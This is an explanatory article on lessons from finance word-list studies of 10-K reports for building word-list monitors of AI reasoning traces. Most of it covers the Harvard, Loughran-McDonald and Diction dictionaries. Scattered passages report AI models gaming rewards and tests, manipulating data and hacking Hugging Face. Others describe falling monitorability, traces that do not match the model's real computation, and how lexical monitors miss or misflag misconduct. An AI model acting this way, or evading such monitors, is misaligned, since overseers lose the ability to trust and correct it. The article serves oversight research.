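# Word lists for monitoring AI reasoning: lessons from finance text analysis

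## Word lists, company reports and AI reasoning traces

A word list, also called a dictionary or lexicon, is a fixed set of words assigned to a category such as "negative" or "uncertainty". A program counts how often those words occur in a text, and the count, usually divided by the text's length, is used as a measure of the category. Finance and accounting researchers have used word lists for about two decades to measure the tone of newspaper columns, press releases and, above all, American companies' annual reports. More recently, AI researchers have applied them to the text that language models write while working towards an answer. The finance literature is older and larger, and it documents several failures that anyone counting words in AI reasoning is likely to encounter.

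### From text to number

For example, a list of uncertainty words might contain "may", "could" and "uncertain", and a text might read, "Demand may weaken next year, and the cost of the new plant is uncertain. The company could delay the opening." Three of the text's 20 words are on the list, so its uncertainty score is 3 divided by 20, or 15%. Dividing by the total number of words keeps a long report from scoring higher than a short one just because it is longer.

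Researchers call this a "bag of words" method. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011), the study that gave finance its own word lists, describes each document as a vector of word counts, meaning a row of numbers with one entry per word. This discards everything else about the text, including word order and grammar. In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), the finance researcher Paul Tetlock gives two sentences with opposite meanings that category counts cannot distinguish. The first is "No, the economy is not strong", and the second cancels the same denial by putting "It is not that" in front of it. Negation makes counts of positive words especially unreliable, because companies often report bad news by negating a positive word ("did not benefit"). Ignoring word order also means that a reasoning trace that begins in doubt and resolves it can get the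 same score as one that begins confidently and ends in doubt.

### The General Inquirer and the gloomy column

Social scientists were counting words long before finance researchers did. Rockwell and Sinclair, in *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, trace the practice to propaganda studies that researchers did by hand during the Second World War. In 1961 Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard wrote a program for it, the General Inquirer, which ran on an IBM 7090 mainframe, and they published a book about it in 1966. The program went through a text sentence by sentence, stripped common endings from the words, looked up what remained in a dictionary of categories, and counted the categories for each document. It also had rules for words with several senses. The Harvard dictionary had eight entries for "account", for example, so that "on account of" and "to account for" went into different categories.

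The tool was poorly received. In a 1968 review symposium, James Merriman warned that researchers might be putting their own hypotheses into the data and then finding them there. That objection applies to anyone who writes a list and then tests it on the texts that inspired it. It also helps explain why finance researchers were content for years to use the Harvard list, which somebody else had made. As Loughran and McDonald point out, researchers who use that list cannot choose which words count as negative.

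Tetlock ran the General Inquirer over "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column, for 1984 to 1999, and condensed the program's 77 category counts into a single score. The score rose mainly with words for negativity, weakness, failure and falling, so he called it pessimism. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow Jones index returned 8.1 basis points (0.081 percentage points) less the next day, with a t-statistic of 3.94. This drop was larger than the index's average daily gain, but 6.8 basis points of it were recovered within the trading week. Tetlock took the rebound as a sign that the column tracked investors' passing mood, since prices should have stayed down if the column had carried real news about companies.

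Nearly every finance study of this kind uses the terms in that result. A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of a set of values from their average, so a one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism is an ordinary change. A regression coefficient is the change in an outcome that goes with a one-unit rise in a predictor while the other variables in the equation stay fixed. Here it is minus 8.1 basis points. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by an estimate of how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another. Researchers conventionally treat a value above about 2 or below about −2 as unlikely to be due to chance. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variation that the predictors account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

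A relationship can pass the t-test easily and still have a tiny R-squared. Five days of pessimism scores explained 1.52% of the residual variation in Dow returns, which is a lot by the standards of the field (five days of past returns explained 0.16%) but very little for predicting the next day's return. An investor may still profit from a small edge repeated over thousands of days, but someone deciding whether to trust a single answer from an AI system can't average over many cases.

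### What a 10-K is

Most later work moved from newspapers to the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Text Analysis in Financial Disclosures* (Ravula, 2021) traces this requirement to the crash of 1929, after which Congress passed the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 and set up the SEC to restore investors' confidence. Anyone can read the filings in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

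Managers write the 10-K for investors and can be held legally liable for what it says. The chief executive must certify the report, and shareholders can sue under Rule 10b-5 if they believe that managers inflated the share price by leaving out something important. Loughran and McDonald's sample of such cases includes Enron. The legally required certificate contains the words "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud" whether or not anything is wrong, so Loughran and McDonald remove exhibits and tables from each filing before they count words.

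Investors and analysts read a 10-K to find out how the company is likely to fare and what could go wrong. They read the prose because, as Ravula notes, financial figures describe the past and managers can make them look better at reporting time. But the reports are long and complicated, and few people open them. Ravula cites a count showing that the average listed company's report gets only 28.4 requests immediately after filing. A program is appealing because it can score thousands of reports in an afternoon.

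### What a reasoning trace is

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces before it answers a question. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. This improves its answers on mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, gives the length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

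People outside the developer often cannot see this text. Neither company's public interface returns the raw trace. Both offer a thought summary instead, and a different model writes Anthropic's. For most of Anthropic's recent models, the interface omits even the summary by default. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept that companies have reasons to withhold traces, since competitors could train their own models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access. There is some precedent for this, as several developers shared internal models, including raw traces, with the evaluation group METR for a pilot risk assessment. Anyone who runs a model with public weights, however, can read everything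 it writes.

It matters whether words are counted in a full trace or in its summary, because a count over a summary measures the summarizer's wording. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) scored both kinds of text by counting hedge markers ("maybe", "not sure") and verify markers ("let me check"). About 35% of the summaries contained no hedge markers, compared with 18% of the full traces. Compression may not fully explain the gap, since the summaries and the full traces came from different models, and the summaries varied widely. More than half of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedge markers, compared with under 1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

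### Two things a reader may want to know

Some readers of a trace want to know whether the answer is right. A hospital or law firm, for example, would like to accept a model's sound answers and send the doubtful ones to a person. Other readers, mostly developers and safety researchers, want to know whether the model is doing something it should not. Korbak and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models exploit flaws in their training rewards or manipulate data, this is often explicit in their traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors with access only to a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that can read its reasoning. After OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said, according to Davies and Bearman, that its trace monitor would probably have caught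 them if it had been running.

Word lists have practical advantages for either purpose. Matching words takes very little computation, whereas a common way of estimating a model's uncertainty is to have it answer the same question ten times and see how far the answers agree. A published list is also transparent, because anyone who doubts a score can look up which words produced it. The method also needs only the text. Some other techniques need the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, or its internal numerical states, and Pandey and colleagues point out that commercial services do not supply those probabilities for reasoning text.

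A word list that detects doubt may still be useless for detecting misconduct, and vice versa. Doubt has a fairly stable vocabulary, and a tester can check the score against the answer key, but the words that reveal misconduct depend on the task. A model that games a programming test might write, "The grader only looks at the output file, so I'll put the expected values there," without any hedging. An honest model stuck on a hard problem may hedge in every sentence.

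Misconduct is also rarer than error, at least in ordinary use, and this changes what an alarm is worth. Recall is the share of true cases that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are true cases. The base rate is how common true cases are to begin with. Suppose a lexical monitor, a program that flags traces by matching them against a word list, catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and someone runs it on 10,000 traces:

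| Target | Base rate | True cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 400 | 80% |
| Misconduct | 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |

Recall is the same in both rows, but about six in seven flags in the second row are mistakes. Studies of AI reasoning often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but easy to overinterpret. When true cases are rare, a monitor with a good AUROC can still produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

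### Where the comparison is weak

Managers choose their words deliberately. They know the company's affairs and that investors and lawyers will read the report, and they can be sued over a misleading sentence. Lawyers and auditors may also review the wording. If managers learn that machines count certain words, they can avoid them, and there is evidence that some did.

A language model has no comparable legal position, and its wording habits come from training. That training often includes reinforcement learning, which scores a model's many attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait", which many models write before they reconsider a step, through the training histories of open models. Across 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models without the habit,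 mathematics scores rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. When developers instead trained such models on existing reasoning traces, 13 out of 14 began using the word. A model that often writes "wait" may therefore have picked it up from its training texts, and another model may reason about as well without it.

A model's trace can fail to match the computation behind its answer without any concealment, for instance when the text justifies an answer that the model had in effect already reached, whereas an evasive manager knows the facts and withholds them. Davies and Bearman list this mismatch among the documented failures of trace monitoring. They also report that the newest models are harder to monitor than their predecessors. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Google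 DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" than its past models, though its traces remain legible. Training that rewards or penalizes what a trace contains can also shift a model's vocabulary without anyone intending it, while a company has to notice that machines are reading its reports before it adapts its prose to them.

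## Why general dictionaries misread financial reports

The Harvard list came from psychology and sociology, where "tax", "cost" and "liability" plausibly suggest burdens. In a 10-K annual report, they are ordinary accounting terms. Loughran and McDonald ran the list over 50,115 of these reports, about 2.5 billion words, filed by 8,341 companies between 1994 and 2008. They concluded that 73.8% of the "negative" words they counted usually have no negative meaning in finance.

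### What the Harvard list counts

The original list has 2,005 words. Loughran and McDonald added other forms of the same words ("accidents" and "accidental" for "accident"), which brought it to 4,187. They picked these forms individually, because an automatic rule would have added "odds" for "odd" and "bitters" for "bitter".

The 73.8% is a share of all matches in the filings. It is not a share of the entries on the list, and the two can differ widely because a few entries produce most of the matches. These are some of the 15 most frequent:

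| Word | Share of all Harvard "negative" matches | Usual meaning in a 10-K |
|---|---|---|
| tax | 4.83% | tax paid or owed |
| costs | 4.61% | ordinary spending |
| loss | 3.77% | a financial loss |
| capital | 3.62% | funding |
| liabilities | 2.66% | obligations on the balance sheet |
| board | 2.13% | the board of directors |
| foreign | 1.68% | operations abroad |
| vice | 1.52% | part of "vice president" |

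Of these eight words, only "loss" is on Loughran and McDonald's list of negative words for finance. The seven most frequent words on the Harvard list account for more than a quarter of its matches. The 30 most frequent, which are under 1% of the entries, account for 59%. Only five of those 30 ("loss", "losses", "impairment", "against" and "adverse") are on the finance list.

This concentration is an instance of Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. Any large body of text has a few very common words and many rare ones. In the 10-K sample, "loss" occurs 1.79 million times and "aggravates" ten times. A score that adds up matches therefore depends almost entirely on whether the most common words are on the right list, and hundreds of mistakes among the rare words would barely change it.

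The median 10-K has about 20,000 words. At the average rate of 3.79%, the Harvard list would count about 760 of them as negative, of which some 560 would be neutral. The finance list, at 1.39%, would count about 280. The Harvard list would also miss roughly 80 of these, since it omits "litigation", "restated", "misstatement" and "felony".

The 73.8% figure depends on Loughran and McDonald's own judgment of which words are negative, and they were proposing a rival list. They treat "risk", "risks", "decrease", "lower", "charge", "charges" and "excess" as neutral, and a reader could reasonably object to several of those. They left out "decrease" because a decrease in costs is good news and a decrease in revenues is bad. But the seven words together make up about 8% of the Harvard matches, so even if all of them were negative, about two-thirds of the matches would still be neutral.

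The error can also distort comparisons between parts of the same document. In the 10-K's Management's Discussion and Analysis section, managers explain the company's results in their own words. The median share of Harvard negative words is 4.79% in that section and 3.84% in the full filing, which makes managers seem much more negative in the discussion section. On the finance list, the shares are nearly the same, at 1.43% and 1.36%. Much of the apparent negativity comes from words about spending. "Cost", "costs", "expense" and "expenses" make up 20% of the Harvard matches in the discussion section, compared with 14% in the full filing.

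### The Diction audit

Accounting researchers often used another general tool, the commercial program Diction. They usually measured optimism by combining its word groups for praise, satisfaction and inspiration (686 words), and pessimism by combining its groups for blame, hardship and denial (920 words). In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) checked these words against 10-Ks in the same way. They judged that about 83% of the optimistic words and 70% of the pessimistic words appearing in the filings were probably misclassified. The frequent "optimistic" words included "respect", "security", "power" and "authority". A filing therefore scores as more optimistic when it uses the phrase "with respect to" or describes a "security" the company has issued.

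The words "not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic count, so even the "not" in a reassuring sentence such as "We do not expect further losses" would add to it.

*The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) reports that the audit covered 77,158 filings from 1994 to 2012 and compares the two tools' scores. Diction's optimism score had a slight negative correlation with the share of positive words from the finance list, so the two could rank the same companies in opposite orders. But the two negative scores were highly correlated, even though most of Diction's pessimistic words were wrong. Someone who checks a new word list only by correlating it with an old one could easily miss an error this large.

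Researchers had already published findings that relied on Diction. *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance* (Loughran and McDonald, 2016), a survey of the field, describes a study by Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman in which a one-standard-deviation rise in Diction's net optimism was associated with a 52% rise in the likelihood that shareholders would sue. The audit does not refute this result, because it scored 10-Ks and the study scored earnings announcements, but it does raise the question of which words drove the result. In another study covered by the survey, Davis and colleagues scored managers' tone on earnings calls with three sets of lists. Tone was associated with later operating performance when they used either of two finance lists, but not when they used Diction.

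### Noise and false correlation

Misclassified words can do two quite different kinds of damage. Words like "costs" and "board" appear in nearly every filing, and how often they appear has little to do with how the company is doing. They add noise. Suppose the share of truly negative words varies between companies with variance S, and the share of neutral words wrongly counted as negative varies independently with variance N. A regression on the combined score then recovers, on average, only this fraction of the true effect:

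S / (S + N)

If the neutral words vary as much as the negative ones, the estimated effect is half its real size. This bias, called attenuation, makes a researcher likely to overlook a real relationship, and collecting more filings does not correct the estimate.

Other words indicate a company's industry. "Mine" is the most common Harvard negative word in the filings of both precious-metals and coal companies, where it appears in the names of mines and in descriptions of operations. "Cancer" ranks tenth in pharmaceutical companies' filings, "crude" ranks seventh in oil companies' filings, "tire" is in the top 20 for car makers, and "capital" ranks first in banking. Loughran and McDonald cite an extreme case, the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, in which "mine" accounted for over 25% of the negative word count.

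These words can make a report's tone seem related to stock returns when it isn't. Suppose the gold price drops and mining shares drop with it. Mining companies' filings are full of "mine", so a researcher using the Harvard list would find that companies with "negative" reports had poor returns, even though no manager had written anything gloomy. A larger sample makes this mistake look more certain, because mining companies keep using the word and their shares keep moving together.

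Researchers can partly correct for industry differences by adding an indicator for each industry to the regression, as Loughran and McDonald did for 48 industries. This removes average differences between industries, but not differences within one, for example between a company that names its mines on every page and one that mostly writes about "properties". Misclassified words can also reflect things other than industry. Loughran and McDonald warn that if a program ignores capital letters and counts "may" as a sign of uncertainty, the results will show a strong seasonal pattern, because the program is also counting the month of May. If "best" is a positive word, the retailer Best Buy's reports will score as unusually positive.

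### Whether weighting makes a special list unnecessary

Loughran and McDonald's own results contain the best evidence against the need for a finance list. When they measured tone as the share of a filing's words that appeared on a list, the Harvard list had no significant relationship with share returns around the filing date (a t-statistic of −1.35), while the finance list did (−2.64). When they used term weighting, which reduces the effect of repeated words and gives more weight to words found in few documents, the t-statistics were −3.16 for the Harvard list and −3.11 for the finance list. They describe the two as essentially identical in impact.

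"Tax", "costs" and "board" caused most of the noise, and the weighting rule reduces them to almost nothing because they appear in the vast majority of 10-Ks. The rule uses no information about meaning, so it also cuts words that are truly negative. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of filings, and its weight falls by more than 90%.

Weighting works much less well for words that identify an industry. It reduces the effect of repeating "mine" in a mining company's report, but it also gives more weight to words that few other companies use, which probably include "mine", "crude" and "cancer". Loughran and McDonald argue that some of the Harvard list's apparent success may come from words like these. They therefore still recommend their own list, even though the two lists perform equally well with weighting.

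Other studies disagree about how useful weighting is. Jegadeesh and Wu (2013), in *Word power*, found that choosing the right weights matters at least as much as having a complete and accurate list. They based the weights on how share prices had reacted to filings containing each word. *Measuring qualitative information in capital markets research* (2016), which compared methods on earnings announcements, found that lists made for finance predicted the market's reaction better than general ones, and that weighting by rarity added little to counting all words equally. The 10-K results help reconcile these findings. Weighting helped the Harvard list a great deal and the finance list only slightly, as would be expected if it mainly reduces the influence of common words that should not have been on the list.

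Weighting can bring two lists' results closer together by weakening both. Loughran and McDonald also scored the documents that 3,623 companies filed when they sold new shares, and correlated the negative score with the discount at which the shares were sold. When the score was the unweighted share of negative words, the correlation was 0.064 for the finance list and 0.042 for the Harvard list. Weighting reduced these correlations to 0.029 and 0.026. All four are tiny and were calculated without control variables, so they are weaker evidence than the 10-K regressions.

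A general list with suitable weights can therefore find an average relationship between tone and returns in 10-Ks, so a special list is not strictly necessary for that purpose. Loughran and McDonald acknowledge in their survey that different dictionaries often give very similar results. They also caution that there are many possible weighting rules, so a researcher can try several and report the one that works. The case for a special list is stronger when someone must act on a single score, whether for one mining company or one AI answer.

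### Mismatch within finance

A list made for 10-Ks can fail on other financial texts. "Question" is on the finance list as a negative word, which makes some sense in a legal document, where somebody may question a company's accounts. On an earnings call, where executives present quarterly results and then take questions from analysts, it mostly means that an analyst is about to speak. Keith and Stent (2019), in *Modeling financial analysts' decision making via the pragmatics and semantics of earnings calls*, deleted "question" and "questions" from the list before they scored 12,285 calls. If they had kept them, the negative score would partly have measured how many questions analysts asked.

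Allee and DeAngelis had made the same deletion in an earlier study of calls, which Loughran and McDonald describe as a promising way to adapt a list. They also stopped counting "good" as positive before "morning", "afternoon", "day" or "evening", and "effective" before "income", "tax" or "rate", since an "effective tax rate" is the rate a company actually pays. These changes are small, but greetings and tax rates come up on almost every call.

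Keith and Stent also combined the finance list with a general sentiment dictionary, because people speak less formally on calls than they write in filings. Fourteen words, including "overcome", "exonerate", "conviction" and "challenging", were positive in the general dictionary and negative in the finance list. Keith and Stent followed the finance list for all 14. This is right for "conviction" when it means a guilty verdict, but not when an executive speaks of "our conviction that demand will recover".

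Economists found that the finance list fits newspapers poorly. Barbaglia, Consoli and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text*, searched about 13 million American and British news articles for the terms on all the Loughran-McDonald lists. About half of the terms (2,057) never appeared, and another 615 appeared ten times or less. Journalists seldom use words like "obligor" or "pledgor". The lists also omit "fall" and "rise", which occurred over 56,000 and 54,000 times in the economic news they sampled.

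Barbaglia and colleagues built their own economic lexicon and had ten people rate each word as used in an economic phrase. Of the finance list's negative words that their lexicon rated positive or negative, 1,080 were rated negative and 94 positive. So the finance list is mostly right about the words it contains, and its main weakness in news is the words it leaves out. Adding those words is not straightforward, because a word like "rise" is good news about wages and bad news about unemployment. Loughran and McDonald excluded "increase" and "decrease" because of the same ambiguity.

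Yet the mismatch did less harm than you would expect from these figures. Barbaglia and colleagues turned each lexicon into a monthly index of pessimism in American economic news from 1980 to 2020. The finance list's index correlated at 0.82 with the index from their own lexicon. It also correlated more strongly than theirs with a well-known survey of American consumer confidence (−0.61 compared with −0.55). Their index was better at predicting recessions three months ahead, and once the forecast included it, the finance list's index added nothing significant.

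The agreement weakens as the amount of text shrinks. The correlation between the two indices drops from 0.82 at monthly frequency to 0.66 at daily frequency. The two lexicons often give individual sentences scores of opposite sign, particularly sentences with few words from either lexicon. Many of these errors cancel out over a month of news, but a single reasoning trace may have too few sentences for that to happen.

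### Auditing a list

The procedure that exposed these errors takes little work to copy. Anyone building a lexical monitor can run the list over a large sample of the texts it will be used on and rank the matched words by frequency. Loughran and McDonald want every study that uses word lists to report this ranking, so that readers can see whether a few wrong words are driving the result. Their own list needs the same check. Its 25 most frequent negative words, about 1% of the total, make up about 44% of its matches in annual and quarterly reports. The top 30 in the 10-K sample include "closing", "force" and "critical", which could easily come from "closing price", "sales force" and "critical accounting policies".

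The next step is to read the most frequent words in context. Twenty random passages for each of the top 25 words make 500 short passages, which one person can read in a few days. Even experts need this context. Sedinkina, Breitkopf and Schütze (2019), in *Automatic Domain Adaptation Outperforms Manual Domain Adaptation for Predicting Financial Outcomes*, compared the finance list with one that a program had derived from the Harvard list by learning how companies use each word in 10-Ks. They concluded that experts make mistakes when they judge words in isolation, because the everyday meaning comes to mind first, and that people who compile lists should see each word in passages from the texts they want to analyze.

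Reading passages also reveals faults in the program that prepares the text. In one 2004 filing, Potomac Electric Power formatted all its paragraphs as tables. A program that removes tables before counting words, as Loughran and McDonald's does, would have deleted the prose. They note that such formatting problems are more common in some years and among companies of certain sizes, so the problems can bias a comparison as well as add noise.

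The builder should then repeat the ranking for each subject area. The word "mine" is not among the top 30 Harvard words across all industries, but the breakdown by industry shows that it dominates the scores of mining companies. For AI reasoning, the natural groups would be subjects like medicine, law, programming and mathematics, since a word like "risk" or "probability" may come from the question and not reflect the model's confidence. The builder should also break down error rates by subject. Keith and Stent trained a model on word counts from earnings calls to predict how analysts would change their price targets, and it did almost 2.5 times worse on companies that produce materials than on utilities.

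If a word looks doubtful, the builder can remove it, score the texts again and see whether the result holds. None of these checks will find a word that is missing from the list, because a ranking of matches contains only listed words. Barbaglia and colleagues found "fall" and "rise" because they started from the news articles and looked at which words journalists used to describe the economy.

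## Building an uncertainty list and turning matches into a score

Loughran and McDonald also started from the documents, using a program to list every word in the 10-Ks filed from 1994 to 2008. They then went through the common words themselves and decided which belonged in each of six categories. Two of these categories, uncertainty and weak modal words, are the closest thing in finance to a list of hedges, so they are natural to try on AI reasoning.

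### Cleaning the text

A 10-K comes from EDGAR as a single text file that contains a lot besides prose. The *Internet Appendix for "When is a Liability not a Liability?"* (2011) lists, in order, the steps a program takes to clean the file. The program first deletes encoded images, the SEC's header page and the exhibits. It then deletes tables in which more than 25% of the characters are numbers. It keeps the other tables because some companies put all their text inside table markings. A rule that removed every table would have deleted the prose in Potomac Electric Power's 2004 filing, but this program would probably have kept it. Next, the program strips out web formatting, which in some filings takes up more space than the content. It then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are unbroken runs of two or more letters or hyphens.

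The program counts a token as a word only if it appears in a master dictionary. Loughran and McDonald started with 2of12inf, a public list of more than 80,000 common English words that excludes names, abbreviations and acronyms, and added over 800 words that companies use in 10-Ks. According to their survey, the only proper noun they included was "Scholes", from the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. The score's denominator is the filing's length, measured as the number of its tokens that appear in the master dictionary.

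A reasoning trace needs similar cleaning. Code and equations correspond to tables, and the question a model restates at the start corresponds to an exhibit, since its wording comes from the user. Deleting the question may not be enough, though. *Textual Analysis in Finance* (Loughran and McDonald, 2020) describes an experiment by Murphy, Purda and Skillicorn in which participants drafted part of an annual report from a finance chief's memo. When the experimenters added negative words such as "concern" and "impair" to the memo, participants unknowingly carried its language into their drafts. If models do the same, a question full of "may" and "risk" will raise the trace's score even after the question is deleted.

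### Choosing the words

Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of filings and considered how companies most likely use it. EDGAR held 121,217 annual reports for those years, so a word had to appear in about 6,000 of them. They relied on their own judgment and do not describe asking other people to classify the words independently, which would have shown how often reasonable judges disagree.

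As with the Harvard list, Loughran and McDonald then added each word's other forms individually, including forms too rare to pass the 5% threshold. The usual alternative is stemming, in which a program cuts off word endings so that related words share a root, but this treats pairs like "odd" and "odds" as the same word. They report that listing each form causes fewer errors than stemming when measuring tone.

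The 5% rule keeps out strong words that companies seldom use. "Tumble", "plunge" and "blame" are missing from the negative list, although other researchers trained software on news articles and share prices that classified all three as negative. Loughran and McDonald's master dictionary, which counts words in several decades of annual reports, lists 371 uses of "tumble" and 140,029 of "slowdown". These omissions matter more when the list is applied to newspapers, where such words are more common.

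Someone building a list for reasoning traces could apply the 5% rule to them. Copying the finished list is riskier because it can contain only words that managers write in formal reports, which excludes words like "hmm". Larcker and Zakolyukina, who studied how executives speak on earnings calls, made their own category of hesitations that included "hmmm", "huh" and "umm". Researchers who built hedge lists for AI reasoning went further and made a separate list for each model.

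### The uncertainty and modal lists

The six lists differ greatly in size, and a list's size says little about how many matches it will produce:

| List | Words in 2011 | Examples | Average share of a 10-K's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,337 | felony, litigation, restated | 1.39% |
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, contingency, depend | 1.20% |
| Litigious | 731 | claimant, testimony, tort | 1.10% |
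| Positive | 353 | achieve, efficient, profitable | 0.75% |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly | 0.43% |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, must, will | 0.26% |

The uncertainty list has about an eighth as many words as the negative list but produces almost as many matches. A median 10-K of 20,000 words contains about 240 matches from the uncertainty list.

Modal verbs express possibility ("might") or necessity ("must"). Loughran and McDonald took the distinction between weak and strong modals from a textbook on academic writing and added other words that show how confident a writer is, such as "possibly" and "always". The strong list is an imperfect measure of confidence because "will" is also the ordinary way to refer to the future, and "must" in a 10-K often describes a legal duty.

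*Seasoned Equity Issuers' Prospectus Filings* (Huang, Qian and Ramalingegowda, 2020) reports that all 27 weak modal words are also on the uncertainty list. If that was already true in 2011, these words made up under a tenth of the list but more than a third of its matches (0.43 divided by 1.20). A high uncertainty score can therefore come largely from a few words like "could" and "might".

Loughran and McDonald wanted the rest of the list to capture imprecision in general, not only risk. Theil, Štajner and Stuckenschmidt (2018) point out in *Word Embeddings-Based Uncertainty Detection in Financial Disclosures* that the resulting list mixes hedges, such as "probably" and "somewhat", with words that describe risk in the world, such as "volatility" and "anomaly". The sentences "Sales will probably rise", "Fuel prices show high volatility" and "We employ approximately 4,200 people" each add one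 match. A manager who writes the first is unsure, but one who writes the second could be completely sure that prices swing, and the third only gives a rounded number.

Many words are on both the uncertainty list and the negative list. "Volatility", for example, is among the 30 most frequent negative words in 10-Ks. Scores from the different lists are so closely correlated that Loughran and McDonald did not put them all in one regression, because their effects would have been hard to separate. Huang and colleagues note that "risk" and "uncertain" are uncertainty words for Loughran and McDonald but negative words in the Harvard list and in a finance list by Elaine Henry. So one study may report that negative words predict poor earnings and another that uncertainty words do, when both are partly counting the same words.

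### What a high score means

Researchers have interpreted the same counts from these lists quite differently. In *Annual Report Readability, Tone Ambiguity, and the Cost of Borrowing*, Ertugrul, Lei and colleagues (2017) call a high share of uncertainty and weak modal words an ambiguous tone and associate it with managers who hold back bad news. They found that banks charged companies with such reports more for loans. A one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty words went with a 2% increase in the loan spread, the margin a borrower pays over a benchmark interest rate. The average spread was 205 basis points, so the increase was only about 4 basis points. These companies' shares were also more likely to crash later, which would make sense if managers had been holding back bad news.

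*IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language* (Loughran and McDonald, 2013) treats uncertain text in a company's first share prospectus as a lack of definiteness that makes the company harder to value. Huang and colleagues interpret a high score almost the opposite way, calling it a cautionary tone. They suggest that managers use these words to warn investors of bad news, partly to avoid lawsuits. In 2,809 share offerings by listed companies, the language was more cautious in industries where lawsuits are common and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which exposed executives to harsher consequences for inaccurate disclosure.

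All three interpretations could be right for some companies, and a company with an unpredictable business would also score high just by describing it honestly. The count can't separate these cases, but an investor may not need it to, since each is a reason to expect trouble or large price swings. The distinction matters much more to someone monitoring AI reasoning, who needs to know whether a model is unsure of its answer, is answering a question about risk, or habitually adds disclaimers.

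Theil and colleagues tested directly whether the list finds uncertain sentences. Two annotators with knowledge of finance and linguistics labeled 100 sentences from 10-Ks as certain or uncertain. Their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them labeled another 900 sentences, and 130 of the full 1,000 were labeled uncertain. A classifier that used only the words on the list had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.49, so it would find about 64 of the 130 uncertain sentences and wrongly flag about 34 others. Its accuracy was 89.7%, but a program that called every sentence certain would have reached 87%.

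The annotators disagreed about a sentence in which a company called Fidelity said it was "subject to interest rate risk" because its deposits and loans would be repriced at different times. One annotator labeled the sentence uncertain, but it also clearly describes a known risk in the language that regulated companies have to use. If two experts can disagree about "risk" in context, a list that always counts the word as uncertainty will often be wrong.

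### Is a long list safer?

Loughran and McDonald used a long word list instead of keeping only the words with the largest effect on returns. They argued that managers would learn which words hurt them and stop using them if there were only a few, but that a long list would be much harder to avoid. They later added that a researcher who keeps only the words that worked best in past data may be selecting words that did well by chance, which an exhaustive list prevents.

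The second reason is stronger. Loughran and McDonald tested their lists on the same filings they had taken the words from, but the test was not circular because they had chosen the words by meaning, without looking at returns.

A long word list is easier to avoid than it looks, because most of its words contribute little to the score. Of the 2,337 negative words, 30 account for half of all matches, so a manager who wants a lower score can avoid those 30 and ignore the rest. The manager doesn't have to memorize any words either, since the list is free to download and a simple program can highlight every listed word in a draft.

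A better protection for the negative list is that managers cannot avoid some of its most frequent words. "Loss" and "losses" make up 15% of the matches, and a company that lost money will find it hard to report the loss without them. "Impairment", "restated", "litigation" and "plaintiffs" are also hard to avoid. Seven of the 30 most frequent words seem easier to replace: "adverse", "adversely", "decline", "failure", "unable", "negative" and "difficult". Together they make up about 8% of the matches. Removing all seven from an average filing would lower its score by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That could move a company past some competitors, but it would not hide a disastrous year.

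A long list does help when a writer replaces one listed word with another, such as "adverse" with "unfavorable", but not when a good substitute is off the list. "Decline" is on the negative list and "decrease" is not, so a manager can lower the score without changing the information by writing "revenues decreased" instead of "revenues declined". "Decline", "declined" and "declines" make up almost 5% of the negative matches in the section where managers discuss results.

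Other evidence suggests that accurate measurement doesn't require a long list. Jegadeesh and Wu randomly removed half the words from their lists, and the results were not statistically different. This doesn't show that a short list would still work if managers avoided the words on it, because they would drop the words that hurt them most rather than a random half. Theil and colleagues added words that software had found to be used in similar ways in 10-Ks. Expanding the uncertainty list from 297 to 4,170 words raised recall only from 0.49 to 0.54. When an expert cut the expanded list to 475 words, recall was 0.56.

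Henry's finance list has only 85 negative words and lacks even "loss". But according to Loughran and McDonald's survey, Price and colleagues found that on earnings calls it picked up both the immediate market reaction and the later drift in share prices, while the much longer Harvard list did not. Loughran and McDonald also say that large word lists are far more prone to error than a few unambiguous phrases, such as "non-GAAP" for earnings figures that depart from standard accounting rules. Long lists may be harder to avoid, but they may also be less accurate because they contain more ambiguous words.

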